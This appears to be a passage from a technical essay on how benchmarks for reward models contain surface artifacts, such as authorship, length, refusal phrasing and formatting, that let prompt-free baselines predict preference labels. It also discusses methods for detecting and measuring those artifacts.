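| LLMBar Manual | 46 | Answer to the prompt | Hand-made trick answer |
| Refusals Dangerous, Offensive | 100, 100 | Refusal by GPT-3.5 | Harmful answer by Dolphin, an uncensored Mistral 7B |
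| Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless response | Harmful response |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refusal | Compliance |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Compliance | Refusal |
| Math | 447 | Human reference solution | Wrong solution by a fine-tuned GPT-4 |
| Code, six languages | 164 each | Correct code | Code with a bug |

Each AlpacaEval subset compares the same two models, so anyone who can tell which model wrote a response also knows its label. The models are probably easy to tell apart. Lambert and colleagues rejected one candidate pair for AlpacaEval Easy because of factual errors. It contains two recipes for chocolate chip cookies. GPT-4 Turbo's has a list of ingredients and ten numbered steps, while Alpaca's is a single short paragraph. For AlpacaEval Length, Lambert and colleagues picked two models with nearly equal average response lengths (1,790 and 1,774 characters). That should make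 length less useful for predicting the label, but it doesn't remove any other differences between the models.

In MT Bench, the overlap between the models that wrote chosen responses and those that wrote rejected ones differs by subset. Of the eight models that supplied rejected responses in the Easy subset, only one also supplied chosen responses, compared with 15 of 20 in the Hard subset. Authorship should therefore be a strong cue in Easy and a weak one in Hard. Lambert and colleagues also noticed that responses with very low ratings were often gibberish or repetitive, which is obvious without the prompt.

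In the two Refusals subsets, every chosen response is a refusal and comes from GPT-3.5. A probe that solves these pairs may have learned to recognize refusals or to recognize GPT-3.5, and we can't tell which from these pairs. In XSTest Should Respond, the refusal is the rejected response, because the prompts only sound dangerous. Always picking the refusal would therefore get at most 490 of the 740 Safety pairs right, or 66%. A text classifier could do better, because the other response is usually harmful when the refusal is chosen and harmless when the refusal is rejected.

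It could also learn a more trivial cue, the wording of one stock refusal. When no model had refused a prompt, Lambert and colleagues used the refusal "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Models rarely refuse harmless prompts, so this exact wording probably occurs mostly among the rejected responses.

In the math pairs, authorship again predicts every label, because people wrote all the chosen solutions and a model wrote all the rejected ones. For code, Lambert and colleagues took both solutions from an existing dataset, HumanEvalPack, and don't state who wrote them. The two solutions often differ by only one or two tokens, so writing style should matter much less. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the formats of the reasoning data may contain spurious correlations. Any artifact in the math pairs could greatly affect the Reasoning score, which counts math and code equally even though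 there are more than twice as many code pairs. A baseline that got every math pair right and guessed on code would score 75% on Reasoning.

### Scores far below chance

Published reward model scores can reveal a cue before anyone trains a probe. Three reward models near the bottom of the Reasoning results scored 4.3%, 8.7% and 10.7% on the math pairs. A model can only be wrong this consistently if it separates the human solutions from the machine-written ones almost perfectly and then scores the wrong group higher. Reversing the lowest-scoring model's choices would get 95.7% of the pairs right.

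These models were given the problems too, so the reversed score is not a blind accuracy. But a model that could judge the math would hardly choose the wrong solution 96% of the time, so the score probably reflects how the solutions looked. Removing the problems from the input would test this. If accuracy stayed near 4%, the solutions alone would be enough to identify who wrote them.

The same model, a small one built on DeBERTa-v3-large, got one of 164 code pairs right in one programming language and all 164 in another. Ties, which RewardBench counts as failures, could explain the very low score but not the perfect one. A small difference in layout between the correct and buggy files is a plausible explanation, and a character-by-character comparison would find it.

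Scores below chance are less surprising on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the pairs were designed to fool language models used as judges. Zephyr-7b-gemma scored 17.4% on the 92 GPTInst pairs, in which the rejected responses look good but answer the wrong prompt. A probe trained on some of these pairs could learn to score responses lower for the features that make the rejected ones look good, and would then do well on the other pairs.

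### Who wrote what in RewardBench 2

In RewardBench 2, most prompts come with one chosen and three rejected responses. Ties is the exception, with several valid answers per prompt.

| Domain | Prompts | Models in the pool | Chosen response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 9 | Accurate | Inaccurate, some by models told to make subtle errors |
| Precise IF (instruction following) | 160 | 5 | Meets an added constraint | Miss the constraint, same model |
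| Math | 183 | 8 | Correct | Wrong |
| Safety | 450 | 12 | Declines | Comply |
| Focus | 495 | 8 | Answers the prompt | Answer rewritten versions of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Not listed | Any valid answer | Invalid answers |

The math pairs no longer compare a human-written solution with a model-written one, because models wrote the correct solutions too. Authorship may still help identify the correct solution, since the pool ranges from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, and the better models presumably wrote more of the correct ones.

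Precise IF has the strictest control. Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter "u", and took all four responses to a prompt from one model. They used one model because it was unclear whether a poor response that meets the constraint should beat a good one that doesn't. This also means that recognizing which model wrote a response doesn't help a baseline pick the correct one.

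For Factuality, they tried several ways of picking the rejected responses. Reward models scored lowest when all the errors were ones that models had made without being told to. Instructed errors may be easier to detect because they leave a trace, or just because they are more blatant. Using one model or several to write the four responses made no clear difference, and reward models' scores under the two methods correlated above 0.85. Which model wrote a response therefore seems to have little effect on reward models' scores in this domain, although a probe trained on the labels could still exploit it.

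The Safety domain has no counterpart to XSTest Should Respond. Malik and colleagues describe each set as having one response that declines and three that comply, so a rule that picks the refusal should choose correctly in most of the domain. Whether that is a flaw or what a safety test should reward is a separate question.

Which model wrote a response can also affect how a reward model scores it, even if the reward model has never seen the benchmark. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses by eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same held for those built on Qwen and Tülu. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the reward models by training data. If most of a benchmark's chosen responses came from Llama, reward models built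 on Llama would get a small advantage unrelated to reading the prompt. Malik and colleagues give this as a reason for using many different models.

### An automatic search for patterns

Reading the construction notes produces hypotheses about traces that somebody thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose the hypotheses instead and applied the method to RewardBench 2, which makes their study the most direct published evidence on artifacts in a reward model benchmark. The search has four steps:

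1. GPT-4o reads examples in batches, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns yes or no, for example "the response has more than 300 words".
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code does what its description promises, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. The program also discards near-duplicates.
3. The program runs every pattern on every example. On 70% of the data, it tests whether the pattern is associated with the label.
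4. It repeats the test on the other 30% and keeps only the patterns that pass again.

Steps 3 and 4 use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the labels were unrelated to the pattern. The test holds fixed the number of responses that have the pattern and the number that were chosen.

With hundreds of patterns tested, some would pass by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this by sorting the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest. It finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the pattern at that position and all those before it. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the accepted patterns are false discoveries on average. The procedure is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction.

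A pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without the pattern, and a ratio of 1 means no association. Suppose that 50 of the responses with bullet points were chosen and 50 rejected, while 50 of those without were chosen and 250 rejected. The odds of being chosen are 50/50 = 1 with bullet points and 50/250 = 0.2 without, so the odds ratio is 1/0.2 = 5.

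The cost is low. For a language inference dataset, proposing and checking the patterns cost about $2.40 in model usage.

The table shows some of the patterns that passed in RewardBench 2. Precision is the share of responses with a pattern that have the label the pattern predicts. The last column estimates the blind accuracy of each pattern on its own, using the earlier formula for cues that a response either has or lacks. These estimates are not from the study.

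| Domain (patterns passing) | Pattern | Points to | Odds ratio | Precision (%) | Estimated accuracy on pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (163) | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82 | 65 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81 | 64 |
| Focus | "In summary," | Rejected | 4.94 | 92 | 60 |
| Safety (61) | Prompt about personal information and a refusal phrase | Chosen | 161 | 100 | Uses the prompt |
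| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89 | 53 |
| Safety | Opens with an apology or refusal | Chosen | 15.6 | 78 | 65 |
| Safety | "cannot", "can't" or "unable" | Chosen | 10.2 | 67 | 69 |
| Math (4) | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86 | 60 |
| Factuality (3) | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47 | 52 |
| Ties (195) | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84 | Uses the prompt |
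| Precise IF (0 of 95) | None | – | – | – | – |

### Reading the patterns

UNMASK finds patterns but does not measure blind accuracy. A pattern can have a very high odds ratio and still help with few pairs. Apologetic language, for example, has a higher odds ratio than "cannot" and similar words, but it is so rare that using it to pick the preferred response is barely better than guessing.

The estimates follow from the odds ratio and the precision, given that three quarters of the responses are rejected. Take the first row. Among responses over 300 words, the odds of being rejected are 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. Dividing by 6.39 gives odds of about 0.71 for shorter responses, which means that only 42% of those are rejected. For the overall share to be 75%, about 83% of all responses must be over 300 words. That works out to 90% of the rejected responses and 60% of the chosen ones, so picking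 the shorter side of the threshold scores about

50% + (90% − 60%)/2 = 65%

Rounding in the published figures can shift these estimates by a point or two, and by somewhat more for rare patterns. Each estimate covers only one pattern, so a classifier that combined several patterns would probably score higher.

The precisions, like the accuracy on OpenBookQA, should be compared with the base rate. Always guessing "rejected" would be right 75% of the time, so 82% is only a modest improvement.

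In their discussion, Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the largest odds ratio, 161, to apologetic refusals, but their full list assigns it to a refusal phrase combined with a prompt that asks for personal information. A prompt-free baseline can't detect that combination. The exact value also means little, because no rejected response in the held-out data had the pattern. The uncorrected odds ratio would be infinite, and 161 presumably reflects a small correction to avoid dividing by zero.

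The other Safety patterns closely fit how the pairs were built. Refusals and apologies predict the chosen response, while digits and many line breaks predict the rejected one, as expected if the compliant answers contain instructions.

The signal in Focus is more surprising, because responses to altered prompts were supposed to show little sign of the alteration. The rewriting may be the cause. The original prompts come from real chats and are often casual, while prompts rewritten by a language model may read like essay questions and draw longer, more structured answers. Comparing the two sets of prompts would test this. Malik and colleagues checked the method for this domain, but not every item, so they could easily have missed an imbalance of this kind.

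In Focus, length and bullet points predict that a response is rejected, whereas many reward models favor both. A reward model with the usual bias would therefore lose points on Focus, and only one that had learned the opposite preference would gain. The same applies to Ties. Ravuru and Srivastava present its length pattern as recovering the known correlation between length and reward, but in their own list the longer responses are the rejected ones.

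Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the Math pattern as a reward for sounding like a teacher, but it may instead come from one model's habit. If one of the eight models in the pool often opens with "let me help you solve this step by step" and usually answers correctly, that phrase will predict the label even though nobody preferred it.

None of the 95 candidates for Precise IF passed. This is expected from how the domain was built, because one model wrote all four responses and the right answer depends on a constraint in the prompt. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that a signal could still exist in a form their yes-or-no patterns can't express. The domain's small size could also explain the result, although Math is about the same size and produced four patterns.

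The held-out test is weaker than it sounds, because the paper describes a split that balances the labels but doesn't mention keeping responses to the same prompt together. In Ties, for example, responses that name a Harry Potter house are more likely to be labeled chosen, with an odds ratio of 3.6. This pattern presumably comes from a question about the houses, and it would "replicate" if answers to that question appeared in both parts of the data. Ties has only 102 prompts with several answers each, so many of its 195 patterns may have a similar origin.

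Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns. They did run such a test on other tasks, where a language model edits a pattern out of a text while preserving its correct label, and the program measures how the classifier's prediction changes. On MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. Removing the pattern with the highest odds ratio had no significant effect on either model, though only 27 edited examples were available to test it. In two sets of film reviews, the classifier relied on none of the 13 patterns they could test, although all 13 predicted the label well. Reward models may therefore rely heavily on the RewardBench 2 patterns or not at all.

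### Removing one group of features

The simplest way to test a suspected source of the signal is to remove it and retrain the baseline. If the baseline uses surface features, the tester leaves out a whole group, such as all the features related to length or to refusals. Overlapping features have to be removed together, as with the negation features in TruthfulQA. If the baseline is a text classifier, the tester edits the responses, for example by stripping the symbols for bold text, lists and headers.

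The classifier needs retraining on the edited text. Otherwise its accuracy may fall just because the input looks unfamiliar. It also helps to test the suspect group of features alone. If a probe scores 70% on the full text, 68% without formatting and 67% on formatting alone, formatting is a usable cue, but other cues carry nearly the same information, so repairing the formatting would hardly lower the blind accuracy. RM-Bench's matched styles allow this kind of comparison without any editing.

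### Cutting the responses short

Truncation shows where the cue appears in the response. The tester trains and tests the probe on the first 20 words of each response, then on the first 50, the first 100 and so on. Refusals and stock openings should give high accuracy at the shortest cutoffs. "In summary," should raise accuracy only when the cutoff is near the end of the response, and instructed factual errors could appear anywhere.

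Truncating responses to a fixed number of words controls for length better than cutting them by a fixed percentage. Cutting a 400-word and a 200-word response in half leaves 200 and 100 words, so the longer one is still twice as long. Cutting both to 100 words removes the length cue.

There is good evidence that the beginning of a response carries much of the signal in preference data. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the first part of each response and tested them on the full RewardBench pairs. They used Gemma 2B, a small language model, and four training datasets, one of which (SHP) has responses written by people.

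| Training data | Full responses (%) | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Using only the first half of each response never lowered the total by more than a point, and using only 40% never lowered it by more than about two. The result for SHP suggests that this isn't just a product of how language models write.

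The totals combine larger gains and losses on individual sections. Cutting the Skywork responses to 40% lowered accuracy on Chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised it on Reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. The gain for RLHFlow at 50% also comes mainly from Reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the later parts of a response add noise. But the paper gives only one score for each setting, so some of these changes may be differences between training runs.

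Unlike a blind test, the experiment gave the reward models the prompt throughout and shortened only the training responses. An early signal is also not necessarily an artifact, since a misunderstanding of the question often shows in a response's first sentence. Comparing a probe with a reward model on the same truncated test pairs would be more informative for a benchmark. If both reach most of their accuracy within the first 20 words, a shared cue in the opening is a likely explanation.

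### Separating the author from the label

The remaining tests need a record of which model wrote each response. To hold out one model, the tester trains the probe on pairs with no responses from that model and tests it on pairs with one. A second probe, trained on the same number of pairs but with that model included, provides the comparison. If the second probe scores 70% and the first 58%, then 12 of the 20 points above chance depend on having seen that model's writing, and the other 8 come from cues that carry over from other models. This test is impossible in AlpacaEval Easy, because removing either model leaves no pairs. Most of RewardBench 2 allows it, with 5 to 12 models per domain, though some of the groups will be small.

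Another approach is to predict the author instead of the label. This separates two questions, namely how well authorship predicts the label and how well the text reveals the author. Suppose that models A and B wrote one response each in 1,000 pairs, and A's response was chosen in 800 of them. Perfect knowledge of the authors would give a blind accuracy of 80%. If a classifier can tell which response is A's in 90% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labels, then picking the response it attributes to A scores

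0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

A response-only probe that scores about 74% on these pairs may have learned only to recognize who wrote each response. If it scores 82%, it must also be using another signal, since identifying every author correctly would give only 80%. High accuracy at recognizing authors is harmless on its own, because if A's responses were chosen in only 500 of the pairs, recognizing them would not help predict which response was chosen.

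If some pairs contain two responses from the same model, the tester can also measure accuracy on those pairs alone. Any accuracy above chance there must come from something other than authorship.

The RewardBench math pairs offer no such subset, because a person wrote every chosen solution and a model every rejected one. But the source dataset could provide a control. Lambert and colleagues left out the problems that the model also solved correctly, where the two solutions differ in authorship but not in correctness. A tester could train a probe on the benchmark's math pairs and run it on these discarded ones. The probe would pick the human solution about half of the time if it had learned to detect errors, and nearly every time if it had learned to detect human authorship.

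## What an above-chance score proves and what it does not

A blind accuracy of 70% proves that the responses alone help predict the label, provided that luck and leaks between folds can't explain it. It doesn't show why they do, because one probe could reach that accuracy using signs of who wrote each response and another using errors in the responses. It also doesn't show whether any reward model uses this information.

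### The best possible blind accuracy

Let η be the probability that response A is the chosen one, given the text of both responses but not the prompt. The best blind guess is the response more likely to be chosen, and this guess is right with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is larger. Averaging over all pairs gives a ceiling for every prompt-free baseline:

best possible blind accuracy = average of max(η, 1 − η) = 50% + average of |η − 50%|

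For example, if η is 90% for 40% of the pairs and 50% for the rest, the ceiling is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%. The second form of the equation shows that the ceiling exceeds 50% unless η is 50% for practically every pair. This is true whether the responses reveal the label for a good reason or a bad one.

The probability η refers to the process that produces the pairs, and depends on which prompts and labels that process could have attached to the same two responses. It does not refer to one finished file, where most response pairs occur once with one label, so a lookup table would score 100%.

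Nobody can observe the ceiling directly. Brown and colleagues treat a probe's held-out score as a lower bound, because a stronger probe might score higher. If a probe scores 70%, the ceiling is at least 70%, within sampling error, but it could be 95%.

### Three reasons for blind success

Sometimes a reader can tell which response is better without seeing the prompt. If one response dates the end of the Second World War to 1945 and the other to 1955, the first is better under almost any prompt. A benchmark of factual accuracy should contain such pairs, although they don't test whether a reward model uses the prompt.

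Responses can also reveal their prompt. Suppose one response begins "Here is a vegan lasagna for six" and the other is a lasagna recipe with ricotta. A reader can infer that the prompt asked for a vegan dish and pick the first. A reader can even do better than chance with "Canberra" and "Sydney", because more people ask for the capital of Australia than for the capital of New South Wales, and Sydney is the usual wrong answer to the first question.

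*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether language models make this kind of inference. The researchers gave four open models multiple-choice tests without the questions, along with 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer letter. Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation, because the models did little better than the baseline when the researchers kept the question but replaced all four options with the correct one, so that only a memory of the right letter could help.

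Next, they had each model write a question that the options might answer, and then answer it. On two of the three tests, this worked about as well as choosing directly. Replacing the invented question with a random one from the same test lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations, so the invented questions contained useful information.

The researchers then read 50 science questions that Llama 2 70B had answered correctly in this way. In 43 cases, one of the options answered the invented question, and in about 18 of those (42%), the invented question meant the same as the original. There were no such matches among 50 incorrectly answered questions. The 42% overstates how often the model recovers the original question, because it comes only from correct answers. If the model answered half of all questions correctly, it would have recovered the original for about 18% of all questions. When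 an invented question was answerable but differed from the original, a person who answered it using a search engine scored 29.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Balepur and colleagues conclude that inferring the question explains only part of the models' success.

The third reason is an artifact of how the test was built. Of the three tests, HellaSwag had the highest blind accuracy, 58.5% with Llama 2. It was also the only one in which people had written the right answers and a language model the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the models detected the difference in style.

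More than one of these reasons can apply to the same pair. For example, when a strong model writes the chosen response and a weak model writes the rejected one, the chosen response may be more accurate and also recognizable by its layout.

### Telling the reasons apart

No single test can distinguish the three reasons, but each should produce different results. The table shows the pattern to expect when only one reason applies.

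| Test | Visible quality | Prompt inferred from the responses | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features alone | Usually near 50% | Usually near 50% | Often well above 50% |
| Same probe on pairs built another way | Accuracy carries over | Carries over if those responses also reveal their prompts | Accuracy falls, sometimes below 50% |
| People judging without the prompt | Above 50% | Above 50%, and they can name the prompt | Near 50% |

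On the revised TruthfulQA, six surface features reached 68.9% on single answers, and a language model trained on the full answers reached 83% on pairs. Counting words can't detect a false statement or reconstruct a question, so the 68.9% mostly reflects how the answers were phrased, although some of the signal from negation may be legitimate. The rest of the 83% could come from any of the three reasons.

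Namjoo and colleagues used the second test. They had a language model write two new sets of 131 questions, each with one true and one false answer, which another model and a person checked. For the natural set, they told the first model not to shape the answers for style. For the flipped set, it gave the false answers the negations, hedges and length typical of true answers in TruthfulQA, and made the true answers bare assertions.

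A classifier trained on TruthfulQA's six surface features scored 59.5% on the natural set and 0% on the flipped set. The 0% mainly confirms that the flip worked. The results of nine classifiers that used the full text are more informative. They scored 53% to 68% on the natural set and 27% to 63% on the flipped set, where five fell below 50%. Those five must have relied heavily on surface form, while the other four had evidently learned something else as well.

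A score can also drop on new pairs because they are harder. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested a model on inference examples where the hypothesis shares most of its words with the premise but doesn't follow from it. The model got 93.6% of these examples right in MultiNLI, its training dataset, and 56.2% in a test set built to expose reliance on shared words. The second set also requires grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as passive constructions, so the drop doesn't measure that reliance alone.

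For the third test, people choose between the responses without seeing the prompt or being told which choices are correct. They can judge visible quality and guess at the prompt, but they can't learn the benchmark's own regularities. If they score 60% and a probe scores 75% on the same pairs, artifacts probably explain much of the difference. The judges should be allowed to look up facts, since otherwise the difference may reflect the probe's better general knowledge. They should also write down the prompt they guessed, to help separate guesses about the prompt from judgments of quality. People also tend to favor long, confident answers, so even their score may include some artifacts. There seems to be no published study of this kind for a reward model benchmark.

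### Refusals in safety pairs

Refusals are hard to classify because all three reasons apply to them. In the Safety domain of RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava found that refusal phrases strongly predict the chosen response. The complying response may contain instructions for a weapon, which are bad under almost any prompt. A refusal is also evidence that the prompt was harmful. And refusals are chosen so often partly because the designers selected prompts that should be refused.

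Joshi and colleagues distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient for it. They define a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it, and has another label, would produce the label in question. The word "not" in an inference example often has high necessity, because removing it can turn a contradiction into something else, but low sufficiency, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

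Refusals work the same way. If the prompt asks for malware, replacing the refusal with working code turns the better response into the worse one. But adding a refusal to an answer about how to stop a frozen program doesn't improve it. So even an ideal reward model must take refusals into account, and removing them from the text would remove part of what the benchmark tests. Joshi and colleagues found that erasing necessary features from a model's internal representation substantially reduced its accuracy.

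Whether blind success on these pairs is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is supposed to show. The pairs can show that a reward model prefers a refusal to instructions for a weapon, but not that it can tell when to refuse, because a model that always prefers refusals would also pass.

### The argument over what counts as an artifact

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a strict rule that no single simple feature should predict the label in a test of language understanding. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. In their view, a system that relies on the word has learned how often words appear in reviews, not how they combine to form meaning. In a preference benchmark, the rule would require responses containing any given word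 to be chosen exactly half the time.

They also model how human bias breaks the rule. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative examples, but that whenever a writer comes across a negative example with the word, they discard it with probability r and draw another. The share of positive examples among those with "amazing" then becomes

1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, this share is 67%. Collecting more data from the same writers does not change it and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

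The accompanying test can be adapted to preference pairs. Take the n pairs in which only one response contains the word, and let p be the share in which that response is chosen. Then

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

If p is 60% and n is 400, z is 4, which is very strong evidence if the word was picked in advance. But Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI with a Bonferroni correction at the 1% level, which raises the threshold for z to about 5. A word with p = 60% would need roughly 600 such pairs to reach it. Most reward model benchmarks are too small to supply that many, so a word-by-word test can find nothing even if the writers were biased.

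In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that almost every feature predicts the label to some extent, even in data that isn't biased in any reasonable sense. Suppose reviewers negate one sentence in ten, whatever their opinion. Positive reviews will then contain a positive adjective 90% of the time, and negative reviews 10%. To make the adjective uninformative, reviewers would have to negate half their sentences, calling a good pizza "not disappointing" as often as "amazing".

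He therefore distinguishes two properties. A feature is informative if it helps predict the label, and the label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature leaves the label the same. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. On this view, only "pizza" is a cue worth removing. Conversely, in a perfectly balanced dataset no single word predicts the label, but changing one word can still reverse it. Statistics alone can't identify an artifact, because somebody who understands the task has to judge whether changing the feature would change the label.

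For preference pairs, the question is whether a careful judge who sees the prompt would change the label if the feature alone changed. Removing an exclamation mark would rarely change the label, but correcting a wrong date might. Length is harder to judge, because an extra paragraph can be padding in one response and the requested explanation in another.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give two arguments against the strict rule. The first is that balancing single words does not remove enough. Suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word occurs equally often with each label, but a model can still memorize the two-word phrases and then misread "not very good". The second argument is that balancing every combination of words leaves nothing to learn.

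They also doubt that complete balance is desirable, since understanding language requires sensible defaults. Brasília is a good default answer to a question about Brazil's capital, even though it would be wrong for 1950. A preference for true statements over false ones is a similar default, and a reward model would be worse without it.

These objections are convincing for benchmarks of general quality, where a good response should often be recognizable on its own. The strict rule suits pairs meant to test whether a response fits its prompt, such as instruction-following pairs. Even there, the choice of what counts as a "simple feature" is somewhat arbitrary, as Gardner and colleagues admit.

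### Artifacts that a blind test cannot find

A blind accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, even if the probe is as good as possible. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* demonstrates this with a doctored version of SNLI. Each premise begins with one of three code words and each hypothesis with one of three others, and the combination determines the label. For example, A in the premise and B in the hypothesis mean entailment, while A and D mean neutral. Every code word appears equally often with every label, so neither word alone helps predict the label, but a model that sees both can get every example right without understanding either sentence.

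The same thing could happen in a benchmark that merges two sources of equal size. Suppose every prompt from the first source ends in a question mark, and the response with a bulleted list is always chosen. No prompt from the second source ends in a question mark, and the response with the list is always rejected. If the responses contain no other clues, the best possible blind accuracy is 50%, but a reward model that uses only lists and question marks would score 100%.

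The paper's example of such a pattern in the original SNLI pairs the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the premise's last noun, "camera". In similar training examples, children smile at cameras, so the combination suggests contradiction. To look for such patterns in preference pairs, a tester can give the probe a small amount of information about the prompt, such as its last noun, length or source. If accuracy rises more than that information should allow, the benchmark probably has an artifact that a blind probe would miss.

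### Models that could ignore the prompt but don't

High blind accuracy does not prove that models ignore the prompt. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI and on a related task in which a model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. They trained the text model RoBERTa with and without the context. On SNLI, it scored 91% with the premise and 70% without it.

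The researchers then selected test examples that were likely to contain artifacts and rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks the ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she sits on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entails it. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times. They made 600 such edits, 300 for each task, and used them to test the model that had trained on full examples.

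| Original label | New label | Accuracy after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |

The average for SNLI is 73%, and the model scored about 75% on the other task. A classifier that saw the full input but relied on word sequences scored only 16% and 24%. The larger model had clearly learned to use the context, although its training data would have let it do fairly well without doing so. It was still susceptible to artifacts. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but the table has an exception at 42%.

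They conclude that a strong blind baseline suggests models might ignore the context but doesn't prove that they do. The same applies to reward models, though the experiment covers only short sentences and one type of model. An equivalent test for preference pairs is to keep both responses and rewrite the prompt so that the rejected response becomes the better one. If the reward model's preference also changes, the model used the prompt on that pair.

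### Why subtracting the blind score fails

If a reward model scores 90% with the prompt and a probe scores 70% without it, we can't conclude that the prompt accounts for 20 points, because two very different reward models can produce these numbers.

Suppose that in 40 of 100 pairs an artifact in the responses gives away the label, and that the other 60 offer no clue without the prompt. A perfect response-only probe gets the 40 right and half of the other 60 by guessing, for a score of 70%. Model 1 ignores the artifact, compares each response with its prompt, and gets 90 pairs right. Model 2 follows the artifact in the 40 pairs and uses the prompt only in the other 60, where it gets 50 right, so it also scores 90%. The prompt accounts for all of Model 1's 40-point margin over chance but only half of Model 2's. Reversing the artifact in those 40 pairs would leave Model 1 at about 90% and drop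 Model 2 to 50%.

Taking both figures from the same model doesn't fully solve the problem. A third model might use the prompt when it has one and the artifact only when the prompt is missing. It would also score 90% and 70%, although the artifact did not contribute to the 90%. The math reward models that Xu and colleagues tested may behave this way, since they often selected good solutions without the question but did much worse when given the wrong one.

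Differences in accuracy can also mislead, because accuracy includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 70% without the prompt and 90% with it. If it guesses at random whenever it can't identify the preferred response, then it identifies that response in 40% of pairs without the prompt and 80% with it, a gain of 40 points rather than 20.

The difference between a model's scores with and without an input is safer to use for comparisons than for estimating what share of a score comes from that input. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score with the video rose from 36.7% to 57.1%. Its blind score rose almost as much, so the gap grew only from 10.8 to 12.4 points. This shows that most of the improvement was available without the video, but not how much of the 57.1% came from using the video.

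If a probe that ignores the prompt scores 70% and a reward model scores 90%, the reward model isn't necessarily using the prompt, because a better probe might also reach 90%. The probe's score is only a lower bound on the best accuracy possible without the prompt. If that best accuracy were known to be 70%, then, barring luck, a reward model that scored 90% would have to be using the prompt.

### Measuring what the prompt adds

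A better measure comes from work on usable information, the amount of information about a label that a given type of model can extract from an input. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a conditional form, which measures what one input adds to another. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) applied usable information to datasets.

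Let Y be the label, R the two responses, X the prompt and V a family of models, such as all the classifiers that fine-tuning BERT can produce. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the responses is

Hᵥ(Y | R) = lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any model in V achieves from R

The unit is the bit. A model that always gives both responses 50% has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and one that is always certain and right has 0. The information that the prompt adds is

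Iᵥ(X → Y | R) = Hᵥ(Y | R) − Hᵥ(Y | R, X)

A tester can estimate how much information the prompt adds about the preference label, beyond what the responses provide, by training one model on the responses alone and another of the same type on the responses with their prompts. For each model, the tester averages −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label on held-out pairs. The estimate is the response-only model's average minus the other model's average.

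Suppose the first model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, and the second is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Their uncertainties are 0.88 and 0.47 bits. Out of 1 bit, the responses alone provide 0.12 and the prompt adds 0.41, more than three times as much, although each raises accuracy by 20 points.

This is still a subtraction, but the second model receives everything the first one does, plus the prompt. In theory the result can't be negative, because the second model could ignore the prompt. Each model also trains on the kind of input it later receives, which avoids the problems an empty prompt can cause in an existing reward model.

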